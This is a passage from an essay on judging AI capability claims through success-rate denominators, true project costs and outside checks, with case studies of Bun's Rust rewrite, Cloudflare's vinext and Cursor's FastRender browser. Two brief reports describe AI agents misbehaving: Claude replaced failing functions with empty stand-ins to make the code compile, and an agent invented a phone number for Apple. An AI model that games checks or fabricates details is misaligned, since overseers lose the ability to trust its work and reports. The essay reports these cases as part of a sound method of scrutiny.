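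The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and these repeat attempts show that this is wrong. Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or about 7%, but it solved one conjecture six times in a row, which would almost never happen if each attempt had a 7% chance. The value of p differs from problem to problem, and few problems have a p close to the average. So it matters whether a developer's hidden attempts were retries of one problem or single tries at many. Retrying a problem that is far beyond the model's ability adds almost nothing to the chance of a success, but each new problem might be one the model can solve easily.

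The rate soon went out of date. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release that month.

### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. In the first round, in February 2026, the organizers posted ten problems for anyone to try and did not grade the answers. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, said in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that a model would offer a confident solution 90% of the time. Most of the solutions in circulation were wrong. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and disclosed in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that for some of them it had presented the best of a few attempts,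 chosen by human judgment. The best-of-five row of the table is a reasonable guide to those answers.

In the second round, the organizers ran everything themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that they gave ten new problems to four systems, each with 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses from university teams. The systems produced 39 solutions, and the organizers attributed the missing fortieth to a technical fault. About 30 expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Before the test, each contributor had registered a statement of what was new in the human proof and how hard it had been to find.

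Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that seven is the combined total for four systems. That makes it a best-of-four figure, although nobody hid anything. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best model at six or seven, so combining the systems added little in this case.

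The choice of problems lowered the score in some ways and raised it in others. Contributors had first tried the problems on weaker models, none of which solved any of the final ten, and the organizers dropped two candidates after AI connected them to existing results. That made the set harder than a random sample. But every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages, and an open problem may have no proof that short. First Proof has also accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, which it spends on creating problems and assessing solutions, not on paying its editors. The organizers published every solution, log and referee report, so readers have little reason to discount the scores because of the donations.

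Scores varied much more between systems in the third round, in October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the number each system got right out of ten: ProofCouncil 9, GPT-6 Astra 7, MerLean 4, Siege 3 and Humanize 0. The average was 4.6, so a headline giving only the winner's score would be accurate but wouldn't show how a system picked at random from the five was likely to do. The organizers had changed both the problems and the scoring, so the rise from the second round isn't a reliable measure of progress.

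### How low rates and famous results fit together

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances in the plane, and the mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances, three of them on Erdős problems. In October its AI proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a strip where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

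All of this is consistent with success rates in the single digits. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 372 problems in OpenAI's main October release came from about 4,000 that it had set its model, a rate of 9%. At that rate, a mathematician, who might seriously attempt a few dozen major problems in a lifetime, would solve only a handful, while a company that can try thousands in a short time will solve hundreds, some of them famous. The average result in the October release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that at $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, each solution costs about $10,000, which is cheap for an important open problem.

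Even a published rate needs close reading. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so full solutions were about 6% of the problems attempted. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%, which shows that a rate means little without the list of problems it covers. OpenAI also said that the zeta-function result, perhaps the most impressive in the release, did not come from its standard procedure. The 9% rate is little evidence of how much effort that result took, or of how many other problems got the same special treatment.

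Low success rates have misled people as well. When Tao reported the figure of 1 to 2% in January, he added that the typical Erdős problem was not yet within reach, which was fair for the models at that time. In February, Scientific American wrote that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems, and three months later AI settled the distance conjecture. A success rate applies only to the models, problems and budget used. Readers who treated the January figure as a lasting limit made a bigger mistake than those who were too impressed by the first few solutions.

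### Ways to estimate the denominator

The price of an attempt puts a rough ceiling on how many went unreported. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten August results, so it could have failed on 1,000 other problems for $2 million, which is little for a company of its size. Cost therefore doesn't rule out a very large number of unreported attempts. Carlini's compiler took a great deal of an expert's attention as well as money. Anthropic could afford 100 such projects, but it would be hard to find the people to run them, so a handful of unreported attempts is more plausible than 100.

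The simplest method is to ask the developer. After the August announcement, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged, without giving a number, that the company had tried other major problems and failed to solve them. The blog post *A Modest Proposal* reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians then called for AI companies to release details of how they achieve their results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October release, OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice and promised statistics on the number of problems attempted.

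It helps to ask how many different tasks the developer tried, how many times it tried each, who picked the attempts to publish, and whether any result got special treatment. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) also reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI ran the same prompt more than once. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. If a developer refuses to answer a direct, public question, Milgrom's argument applies more strongly, because everyone now knows that someone asked and that the developer probably has the figure.

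A project's repository, the online store of its files, can reveal failures that its announcement leaves out. OpenAI's mathematics repository includes a record of corrections, which showed within days of the release that the company had withdrawn three proofs. In a software project, the log of changes may show when work began, how often the programmers started again and which approaches they abandoned. But a developer can choose to upload only the finished version, and projects that failed completely may never have a public repository. The history therefore gives only a minimum for n.

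Advance registration works better. Before starting, the developer publicly states the task, the model, the budget and the number of attempts, so that anyone can see later which results are missing. Medicine adopted registration for drug trials because companies were leaving unfavourable results unpublished. An AI developer could do it with a dated web page. The main drawback is that registration reveals to competitors what the developer is working on, so not registering is only weak evidence that a developer has something to hide.

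Fixed problem lists require no cooperation from the developer. Epoch AI also keeps a list of open problems whose solutions a computer can check and, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026), runs each model four times on every problem with a set budget. A list can help even when a developer works in private. Bloom had chosen his 68 conjectures by August, before OpenAI's October release solved many of them, so OpenAI had no say in which problems were on the list. A developer can't increase the share of such a list that it solves by choosing convenient problems, although it may still have made many attempts at each one.

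Famous open problems also come from a small pool. At the start of 2026, six of the seven Millennium Prize problems were open, including the Riemann hypothesis. If a company tried all six once and solved one, the best-of-six calculation would still favour a 50% success rate over a 2% rate by more than 8 to 1. The pool of obscure open problems has no such limit, so a single solution from it deserves a larger discount.

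The last quantity to estimate is how many groups were trying. By early 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, several start-ups and many hobbyists were all working on Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. The number of groups matters most when they all use the same public model. If 20 teams each give that model one problem and only those that succeed post about it, a model with a 2% success rate will produce at least one such post about a third of the time, even if every team is honest about its own work. But if each team has its own system and reports how many attempts it made, one team's success is as good evidence about its system as it would be if nobody else had tried.

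## What the subsidy paid for

Other teams can use a success rate to estimate how often an attempt like the developer's might work. They also need to know what it would cost them, and the bill a developer publishes usually covers only model usage. To estimate the full cost, a reader can list everything the developer used, identify what an ordinary team would lack, and put a rough price on each item. Besides model usage, which the developer's staff get free, the list may include an unreleased model, an expert operator, existing tests and specifications, failed preparatory runs, and the clean-up after the announcement. Some of these have no price because other teams can't buy them. A team that wants an unreleased model, for example, has to wait for it to go on sale.

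### The Bun rewrite

People download Bun, Anthropic's tool for running JavaScript programs, more than 22 million times a month. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. Mistakes in this caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes, so in May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. He made the translation Bun's main version after 11 days.

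Sumner (2026) begins *Rewriting Bun in Rust* by disclosing that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him and his team, and that he used a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5. He puts the model usage before the merge at about $165,000 at list price. That covers 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 690 million of output and 72 billion of cached input, which is text the model has already processed and can reread at a discount. At $10, $50 and $1 per million tokens respectively, those quantities come to $165,500, so rereading was probably the largest item, at $72,000. At the same rates, a team whose software didn't use the cache would pay more than $800,000.

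Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Anthropic sells usage at a margin, so its own cost was lower than list price. Willison (2026) adds in *9 posts tagged “bun”* that Anthropic's staff don't pay for tokens. Free usage also affects which projects people try. Sumner planned to spend a week testing whether the new model could do the job, and at first he didn't expect it to work. At another company, a manager would have had to approve a six-figure budget for an experiment that the engineer running it expected to fail.

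No outsider could have bought the model in May. US export controls also made Fable unavailable for a time, but by July it was available worldwide, so early access gave Sumner about a two-month lead. He also relied on dynamic workflows, a feature of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code that kept 64 copies of Claude running at once. Without it, he wrote, he would have had to build his own harness.

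Before translating any code, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. He then had agents study every data structure to decide how long each piece of memory had to last, and he tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began undoing one another's work with conflicting version-control commands, so he had to change their instructions. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which he fixed by giving the reviewing agents a stricter rule. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and adjusting the loops that directed them.

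*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* analyzes the project's change history and uses the time zone recorded with each saved change to attribute 6,667 changes to agents and 88 to Sumner. That ratio of 76 to 1 reasonably indicates who typed the code, but it is a poor measure of who directed the work, because an instruction that redirects 64 agents doesn't count as a change to the code.

Eleven days of an engineer's pay is small next to the token bill, but Sumner was unusually well suited to this job. He had written the original program, and years earlier he had ported another large piece of code between languages by hand. Gergely thinks other teams can repeat the process if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well the process will work. A company whose original programmers have left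 may not be able to hire such an engineer at any price.

The tests were probably the most valuable thing Bun already had. Sumner's team had written them in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests could check both versions. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. Even at ten minutes per test, writing that many would take one engineer about five years. Not all of that work should be counted as part of the rewrite, because Bun needed the tests anyway, but a team without them would have to write at least some before it could start.

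Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, doubts that the tests were enough. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why tests good enough to approve a million lines of unreviewed code hadn't caught the bugs in the Zig version. Kelley has an obvious interest in defending his language and writes with open resentment of Sumner, but the question is good. Part of the answer is that a port has an easier target than a new program, since it only has to behave as the old one did. Even so, Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all of which his team has fixed, where the rewrite broke something that used to work. In one, the new code could handle only 270,272 long filenames, down from 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

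### After the merge

Sumner merged the Rust version on 14 May, and its first stable release, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August. The $165,000 doesn't cover any of the work done between those dates.

A week after the merge, Bun (2026) published an AI-generated audit that counted 13,365 "unsafe" blocks in the new code. These blocks let a programmer do things with memory that the compiler can't check. Anyone can repeat the count with a single command. The audit also found errors in supposedly safe functions. It classed about 9,300 of the blocks as removable, but that is a model's judgment and is harder to confirm than the count. An engineer who spent ten minutes checking each of the 9,300 replacements would need about nine months.

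By July, about 4% of the Rust code was inside unsafe blocks, and the other 96% had protection that the Zig version lacked. So Tero Piirainen, a programmer who had moved all his work to Bun, went too far in taking the number of unsafe blocks as a sign that the rewrite hadn't delivered the memory safety that was supposed to justify it. But around 13,000 uses of "unsafe" remained, so most of the clean-up that the audit recommended had yet to happen, and a buyer who paid only for the port would have got only part of that safety.

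The rewrite also lost Bun some trust. yt-dlp, a popular video downloader, can use Bun to run JavaScript. On 20 May its maintainers limited support to versions 1.2.11 to 1.3.14, which excludes the Rust version, and marked even those as deprecated. yt-dlp's *Bun support is now limited and deprecated* (2026) cites "foreseeable compatibility and security issues". Vanek's *yt-dlp's maintainer says Bun is now 'fully vibe-coded'. Support is officially deprecated* (2026) reports that the maintainer was alarmed that Bun seemed to be turning into a project written by AI with little human review. Bun hadn't yet made a stable release of the Rust version, so this is evidence that the rewrite worried an important user, but not that the new code had failed. Still, a company whose customers reacted the same way would lose business, and should include that loss in the cost of the rewrite.

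Anthropic took the opposite view. Sumner wrote that Claude Code had run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, that it started 10% faster on Linux, and that "otherwise, barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) checked part of this on his own computer and found that his copy of Claude Code contained the unreleased version number 1.4.0 and the names of 563 Rust source files. Anthropic would have suffered badly if one of its main products had started crashing, so its decision to ship is strong evidence that it trusted the code. It could also take more risk than most companies, because it employs the people who would fix Bun.

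The most detailed outside test came from Prisma, a database company whose hosting service, Prisma Compute, runs customers' programs on Bun. On the old version of Bun, a program that repeatedly read the same stored file used more and more memory until the system shut it down. In Prisma's test, the old version passed 900 MiB after about 96 reads, while the Rust version peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096. A program on the old version could also wait forever on dead database connections after Prisma paused and resumed it. With the Rust version, the connections recovered in Prisma's tests.

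Prisma had reason to like the result, because it had launched its service on the Rust version before the stable release and wanted customers to feel safe using it. Sumner also quoted its praise in his post. But the memory test is public, so others can run it, and Prisma would have hurt its own service by choosing a worse version. It also claimed only that the new version behaved better under the conditions Prisma cared about. This finding deserves nearly full weight as evidence about those two faults. It is weaker evidence that the switch to Rust removed them, because Bun's team kept fixing leaks after the merge.

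Kelley makes a similar complaint about the program's size, which he says shrank because of engineering unrelated to Rust. Sumner's own numbers partly support him. On Linux, the program went from 88 MB to 70 MB in the preview Sumner measured in July, but the initial rewrite accounted for only 6.8 MB of the 18 MB saved. A team that wants the whole improvement has to pay for the later work too.

The cost of that later work is hard to estimate. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* reports that the release missed its promised date of 7 July and that more than 5,000 proposed changes were awaiting a decision. In the month before he wrote, Bun's main bot had made 15,800 changes and Sumner 790. The port averaged about $24 of model usage per change, and at that rate the bot's month would have cost around $385,000, more than twice as much as the port itself. This is a rough guess,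 since changes vary in size and many of these had nothing to do with the rewrite.

The counts of repaired faults are also hard to interpret, because they combine old bugs, new features and damage from the port. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,900 fixed issues, but that total includes everything since version 1.3.0, which came out months before the rewrite. Version 1.4.1 fixed another 202 issues, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reported 166 more in October. Even the programmer Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes as finding the result "absolutely mind blowing", described it as a million lines that AI wrote and then spent a couple of months refining.

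### Cloudflare's vinext

In February 2026, Cloudflare, which sells web hosting and security, rebuilt Next.js, a popular framework for making websites. The new version, vinext, took a week and about $1,100 of Claude usage. Faulkner claims in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that it covers 94% of Next.js's programming interface. Cloudflare doesn't make Claude, and Faulkner mentions no discount from Anthropic. But Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the project, because vinext makes it easier to run Next.js sites on its servers.

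The most important help came from the people who had made Next.js. Faulkner's team copied tests directly from Next.js, and he also credits its excellent documentation and Vite, a free build tool that already handled much of the difficult work. He says the project wouldn't have gone nearly as well if any one of these had been missing. He also spent a couple of hours planning with Claude and regularly corrected it over more than 800 sessions. LeadDev describes him as an engineering director, so he had experience that a beginner would lack.

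The borrowed tests also had gaps. Hacktron, a company that sells automated security testing, scanned vinext soon after the announcement. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, Pedhapati and Jaiswal list 24 findings they confirmed by hand, four of them critical. In the worst one, a visitor could receive another visitor's login session. The tests missed this because they sent one request at a time, while a busy website handles many at once. In another finding, vinext could store one user's private data and show it to everyone. Next.js avoids this with an unwritten rule its developers learned from failures on real websites, but the tests didn't check for it.

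Hacktron and Vercel, the company behind Next.js, both benefit from such discoveries. Vercel's chief executive, posting as rauchg, announced that his company had found seven vulnerabilities. But Pedhapati and Jaiswal published commands that reproduce the faults, and Cloudflare fixed them. A new implementation can also avoid the original's mistakes. In May, Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that a batch of newly disclosed flaws didn't affect the latest version of vinext. The $1,100 paid for a working prototype, but making it safe took further work by Cloudflare and free security research by Vercel and Hacktron.

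### Repricing the work for a paying team

Suppose a company wants to move a program about as large as Bun to Rust. The program has good tests, but the company's engineers have never run dozens of agents at once. Bun's bill is a reasonable starting point for estimating the cost of model usage. It comes to 16 to 21 cents per line of new code, depending on how one counts the lines, which is close to the figure for Carlini's C compiler. Gergely notes that $165,000 is about a year's base salary for an engineer at a mid-tier US company, so $20,000 a month is a reasonable estimate of an engineer's full cost, including benefits and overhead. The other assumptions below are guesses, which readers can replace with better ones.

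| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | Bun's bill at list price | $165,000 |
| Trials and false starts | About a fifth more usage, for lack of practice | $35,000 |
| Operators | Two engineers for two months | $80,000 |
| **One attempt** | | **$280,000** |
| Repairs after a success | Nine months of engineers' time and $40,000 of usage | $220,000 |
| **Total if the attempt succeeds** | | **$500,000** |

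Even a successful attempt costs three times the published bill. Sumner estimated that doing the work by hand would take three engineers about a year, or $720,000 at the same rate. Human programmers also make mistakes, so it is fair to add three months of repairs, which brings the total to $780,000.

The attempt may also fail. Gergely thinks a team with good tests and a motivated engineer will "more likely than not succeed", so assume a 60% chance. If the company is determined to have its rewrite, it will do the job by hand after a failure. Write A for the cost of an attempt, R for repairs, H for the cost by hand and p for the chance of success:

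expected cost = A + pR + (1 − p)H

With these numbers, the expected cost is $280,000 + 0.6 × $220,000 + 0.4 × $780,000, or $724,000. Doing the work by hand would cost $780,000, so the saving is 7%, rather than the 77% implied by the published bill. If repairs cost another $100,000, there would be no saving.

Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate, as one might for a cheap task, gives a lower figure of about $687,000, including repairs. This calculation assumes that the company can keep trying and that each attempt is equally likely to succeed, which was far from true of Epoch AI's repeated attempts at Erdős problems.

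The AI route is cheaper whenever the chance of success, p, is greater than A/(H − R), which here is exactly 50%. Bun's advantages might give a company a 90% chance of success, for an expected cost of $556,000. A company that first had to spend six months of an engineer's time on tests it wouldn't need for a port by hand would need a 71% chance of success to break even.

The AI route would also save time. With three engineers doing the repairs, it would take nine months on average, counting the failures, against 13 by hand. Sumner thought that Bun couldn't have fixed bugs or added features during a rewrite by hand, so those four months might be worth more than the $56,000 saved. Engineers also tend to underestimate work by hand. Gergely describes rewrites that they expected to take nine months but took 18 or more, and a similar overrun here would make the AI route a much better choice.

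But many companies would never pay to have the work done by hand. Sumner said Bun wouldn't have, and that the realistic alternative was to go on fixing bugs one at a time. For such a company, the $780,000 is irrelevant. It would spend $412,000 on average for a 60% chance of a finished rewrite, so the attempt makes sense only if the finished rewrite is worth at least $687,000 to it.

### When the subsidy matters little

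Claude's ability to port half a million lines of code doesn't depend on who paid for the tokens. A reader interested only in that ability can ignore the free usage and look at the tests, the operator and the model itself. Free usage also does little harm to a cost estimate when the developer publishes its token counts, as Sumner did, because anyone can multiply them by public prices. A subsidy is more of a problem when it includes help that nobody has priced, such as the developer's engineers working alongside a partner.

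The price of a given level of ability has also tended to drop as new models appear, and Gergely suggests saving money now by planning with the most expensive model and leaving the coding and review to cheaper ones. In the example, halving the price of all model usage would cut the expected cost from $724,000 to $612,000, and raising the chance of success from 60% to 80% would save the same amount. A forecaster looking a year or two ahead should therefore expect the token bill to matter less than it does today, while engineers' time and missing tests may remain expensive.

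In some cases, doing the work by hand costs so much more that even a large correction wouldn't change the conclusion. Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known programmer whom Gergely quotes, called Bun's $165,000 "an incredible deal" because no engineer on that salary could have done the same work in 11 days. He added that Fable works best on hard, focused tasks where success is easy to measure.

One can test such a judgment by asking how many times larger the published bill would have to be to change the conclusion. For the company in the example, the $165,000 bill would have to be 4.7 times as large to match the cost of doing the work by hand. Realistic corrections make it 4.4 times as large, so small changes in those corrections could change the conclusion. Faulkner thought that vinext would normally have taken a team months, if not years. Three engineers working for six months would cost $360,000,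 more than 300 times his bill. Cloudflare could have spent $100,000 on security repairs and still have spent far less than that.

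## Inspecting the product and repeating the work

Repricing a project relies on guesses, but when a developer publishes what its AI made, outsiders can replace some of them with observations. The checks below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. A reader can stop once the remaining doubts wouldn't change their decision.

| Check | Rough time | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
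| Read the exact wording | Minutes | Claims the developer never made | Whether the claims it did make are true |
| Find the product | Minutes | A result that exists only in a post or video | Whether the product works |
| Build and run it | Hours | A product that never worked | Who got it working, and how |
| Read its history and dependencies | Hours to days | Undisclosed borrowing from other software | Help that left no trace in the files |
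| Read the logs | Days | Unreported human help or cheating in the logged runs | Runs that nobody logged |
| Test it on unseen inputs | Days | A product that works only on the developer's examples | Whether the AI could make another one |
| Repeat the work with another team | Days to months | A result that only the developer could get | The success rate, unless several teams try |

In January 2026, programmers put a web browser built by AI agents through most of these checks in public, in about two weeks.

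### What Cursor announced

Cursor sells an AI-assisted code editor. On 14 January, its engineer Wilson Lin wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had worked for close to a week on building a browser from scratch and had produced over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works". *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that his post had more than 6 million views. It also quotes an OpenAI engineer who credited the result to his own company's progress. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model, so both companies stood to gain from the story.

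Lin himself never wrote that the browser worked. In the same post, he reported that one other project had passed Cursor's automated checks but still needed careful review, and that Cursor had accepted the code from another and would soon ship it. For the browser, he offered only a video and the remark that building one is extremely difficult. Most of the post is about getting agents to cooperate. When he gave 20 agents equal status and a shared task list, they did only as much work as two or three and avoided the hard jobs. He solved most of this by having some agents plan and others carry out the plans. A careful reader could tell on the first day that Lin was testing a way to organize agents, not vouching for the browser.

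Truell claimed more than Lin did, so someone who had read only Truell's post had much more to check. Hacker News user nindalf quoted him as saying that the part of the browser that draws pages was "from-scratch" and came with a custom engine for JavaScript, the programming language used in web pages. Truell also put the code at more than 3 million lines, while Lin put it at over 1 million.

### Building and running the browser

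Lin linked to the code, which Cursor had named FastRender, so anyone could see that it existed. Two days after the announcement, a pseudonymous programmer tried to compile it and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the project had no build instructions and no version that Cursor had marked as working, and that its automated builds were failing. The programmer checked the last 100 commits, or saved changes, found none that compiled cleanly, and concluded that it had apparently never been possible to build the browser.

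The observations were sound, but the conclusion went too far. A week later, Lin explained in an interview that he had deliberately let the agents commit code with small errors, because requiring every commit to compile would have held up the other agents (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). He said other agents usually fixed the errors within a few commits, so errors didn't accumulate.

If that is right, 100 broken commits in a row are unsurprising. Suppose the code contains an average of five unrelated, short-lived errors at any moment. The chance that a given commit contains none is then e⁻⁵, or less than 1%, by the usual formula for rare, independent events. The 100 commits were also a small sample. The project had nearly 30,000 by the time of the interview, and the agents made thousands an hour at its busiest, so 100 commits could cover just a few minutes.

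A failed build may also reflect the tester's set-up, as may have happened with Carlini's compiler. It could build Linux, but the first complaint on its public issue list, which Kapoor and colleagues cite, was that it couldn't compile "hello world", a minimal test program.

Lin, posting on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, answered his critics by calling the code a "live incubator" for the harness and saying he had merged a newer snapshot that fixed the builds. By 19 January there were also instructions. Willison (2026) followed them and got a working browser window, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post named after Lin's. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. Willison's own blog was legible, with one quotation mark wrongly repeated. He found this very impressive, and took the glitches as a sign that FastRender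 wasn't just a wrapper around an existing browser.

His test showed that there was a browser, at least from 19 January on, but not who had repaired the code. nindalf assumed that Lin had fixed it by hand, and another user asked Lin what he had done after people failed to compile it and who had really made certain commits. A day of repairs by an engineer would barely change an estimate of what the agents can build, but it would matter to a company that wanted to do without the engineer. Cursor could have avoided the dispute by marking a working version before the announcement.

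### Borrowed parts and the project's history

A Rust program lists the libraries it uses in a single file. nindalf checked FastRender's file and found two libraries from Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started, and one that connects to QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. nindalf concluded that FastRender was just Servo "with extra steps".

But the file lists only what a program can use, so people had to read the code to see what FastRender did use. One Hacker News user replied that FastRender relied on Servo for low-level jobs such as splitting a page's source into its basic units, but that most of the layout code was new. The developer of Taffy, a layout library, confirmed that FastRender used Taffy for two modern ways of arranging a page. The developer thought the code for older methods looked custom but similar to Servo's, though without having compared the two closely. The developer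 added that Servo displays Google's home page better than FastRender did in Cursor's screenshot, which would be odd if FastRender were merely Servo.

The JavaScript claim was less accurate. Lin insisted that the engine was custom, and the code did contain a custom engine, which had grown out of a parser he had written himself. But when a user opened a public test page in two versions of FastRender, neither ran any JavaScript. Lin later told Willison that the agents had switched JavaScript off while they were still writing the engine. QuickJS was there because one agent had not waited for the others to finish. Truell's claim of a "custom" engine was therefore fair as a description of some files in the project, but misleading about what the browser could do.

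People never agreed on what "from scratch" means. Lin suggested allowing libraries that other major browsers also use, but conceded that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts, and began removing them. He had never told the agents how much they could borrow. A forecaster can skip this dispute and list what the agents did: they wrote much of the page layout and drawing code, borrowed the HTML parser and part of the layout code, and hadn't got JavaScript working.

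Reading the code also helps an expert judge its quality. The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, who was impressed that FastRender worked at all but said it was "definitely not a good browser engine". He added that Servo and Ladybird each do much more with about a million lines. The line count in the announcement was therefore a poor measure of achievement, and perhaps a bad sign.

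A project's history can also correct claims about how long the work took. Lin began FastRender as a personal project in November and said that Cursor's official research on it had taken about three weeks. He also described Taffy as a leftover from the early days, before FastRender was a full browser. This suggests that the week-long run started from existing code, although only the dated commits could show how much.

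### Reading the logs

An agent's logs record its actions and usually some of its reasoning, so they are the best evidence about autonomy. Lin said that once a run had begun, nobody could steer it, only stop it. That supports the claim of a week without human help. But he also wrote that getting the agents to cooperate took a lot of experimenting with their instructions, and someone had to do that between runs. Complete logs would show how much the instructions changed and whether later versions included hints about the browser itself.

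Seeing even a small part of a log can correct a guess. embedding-shapes suspected that the agents never ran Rust's basic commands for finding errors, but Willison's screenshot of the harness in use on 22 January shows them running one. The screenshot came after the criticism, so it doesn't prove that the agents ran such commands from the start, but it makes Lin's account of short-lived errors more believable.

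Logs can also expose faults that nobody would notice in the finished product. For example, when Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an app, the logs showed that it had invented a phone number for Apple. The researchers warn that the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so finding no faults doesn't prove there were none. A developer can also edit logs or publish only the best run.

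### Trying other inputs and repeating the work

Lin loaded Wikipedia, CNN and FastRender's own project page during the interview, and all three were usable, if a little slow. But Lin had chosen these pages, and he said that the agents had compared screenshots of their work with correct images of the same pages at an earlier stage, so they are a poor test of how FastRender handles the rest of the web. An outsider could run a better test by picking, say, 50 sites at random and counting how many are readable. Willison took a small step in that direction by choosing one site himself, his own blog.

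The most revealing check came from Cursor's critic, embedding-shapes, who set out to build a browser in three days with a single agent and no third-party Rust libraries. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that the result was 20,000 lines long, against about 1.6 million for FastRender. It displayed his blog with everything in the right place except for one missing image. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the mirror site frontpage, embedding-shapes said the agent had used GPT-5.2, the same model as Cursor's swarm, and put the cost at about €19, three days' share of a €200 monthly subscription.

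This repetition was inexact because embedding-shapes directed the agent throughout, while Cursor's agents worked alone. The result confirms that GPT-5.2 could produce a basic browser, and it removes one reason to think that such a task needs hundreds of agents. The two projects also differed in goal and time allowed, and there was only one of each kind, so they don't support an enthusiastic commenter's conclusion that one agent with a human is better than a swarm. Another commenter called the small browser a better demonstration of how to build a browser but a less interesting one, since the open question was how much agents could do without people.

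An unpaid critic's best screenshot should be discounted for selection just as a company's should. After seeing Willison's screenshot of the small browser, one user tried it on various simple websites and found the results disappointing. The user said it did unusually well on Willison's blog and on Hacker News. Some of the faults may have come from the user's old version of Windows, which embedding-shapes hadn't tried.

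Later projects tested claims that the January project had left open. In July, *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compared old and new versions of Cursor's swarm on one task, rebuilding the database SQLite, and reported similar quality at a fraction of the cost. This is a better test of a harness than a single browser with no baseline, although Cursor again ran it. In November, *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) showed a post on the social network X in a browser that Claude had been writing for seven weeks, as an experiment on how a fully autonomous system copes with a large project. X depends heavily on JavaScript, so this browser can probably do something that FastRender couldn't in January. The evidence is again a screenshot, so a careful reader would work through the table again from the top.

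### How far the browser should have moved a belief

It was wrong to conclude from Truell's January post that agents had written a whole browser engine, with working JavaScript, in a week. It was also wrong to conclude from embedding-shapes's report two days later that the agents had produced a million lines of worthless code. The second error may have been worse for a forecaster, because it meant ignoring a real advance.

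The claims deserved very different degrees of skepticism. Truell's claim that the engine was built from scratch deserved a lot, as did any suggestion that the browser was nearly finished. The claim that agents could keep a huge project moving for a week deserved little, since the code and its history were public. The underlying ability to build a basic browser deserved almost none by the end of the month, because an outsider had demonstrated it again with a project a tiny fraction of the size. The announcement even understated the model's ability in one respect, because it gave the impression that such a result required a swarm of agents.

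Willison revised his forecast each time he ran one of the browsers himself, by an amount that roughly fitted what he saw. Early in January he predicted that by 2029 somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI. After running FastRender he wrote that he might have been off by three years, but he didn't expect such projects to compete with Chrome any time soon. After running the one-agent browser he raised his forecast for 2029 to a browser good enough for everyday use, built by a small team with AI.

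### What developers should report

Outsiders had to spend two weeks on questions that Cursor could have answered in a page. In May 2026, Kapoor and colleagues published recommendations for reporting open-world evaluations, which are long, realistic tests. They count both FastRender and Carlini's compiler as examples. They also consider whether people may help a stuck agent when they classify a test, but no single feature is decisive. They found that almost every published example lacked at least one important element of good reporting.

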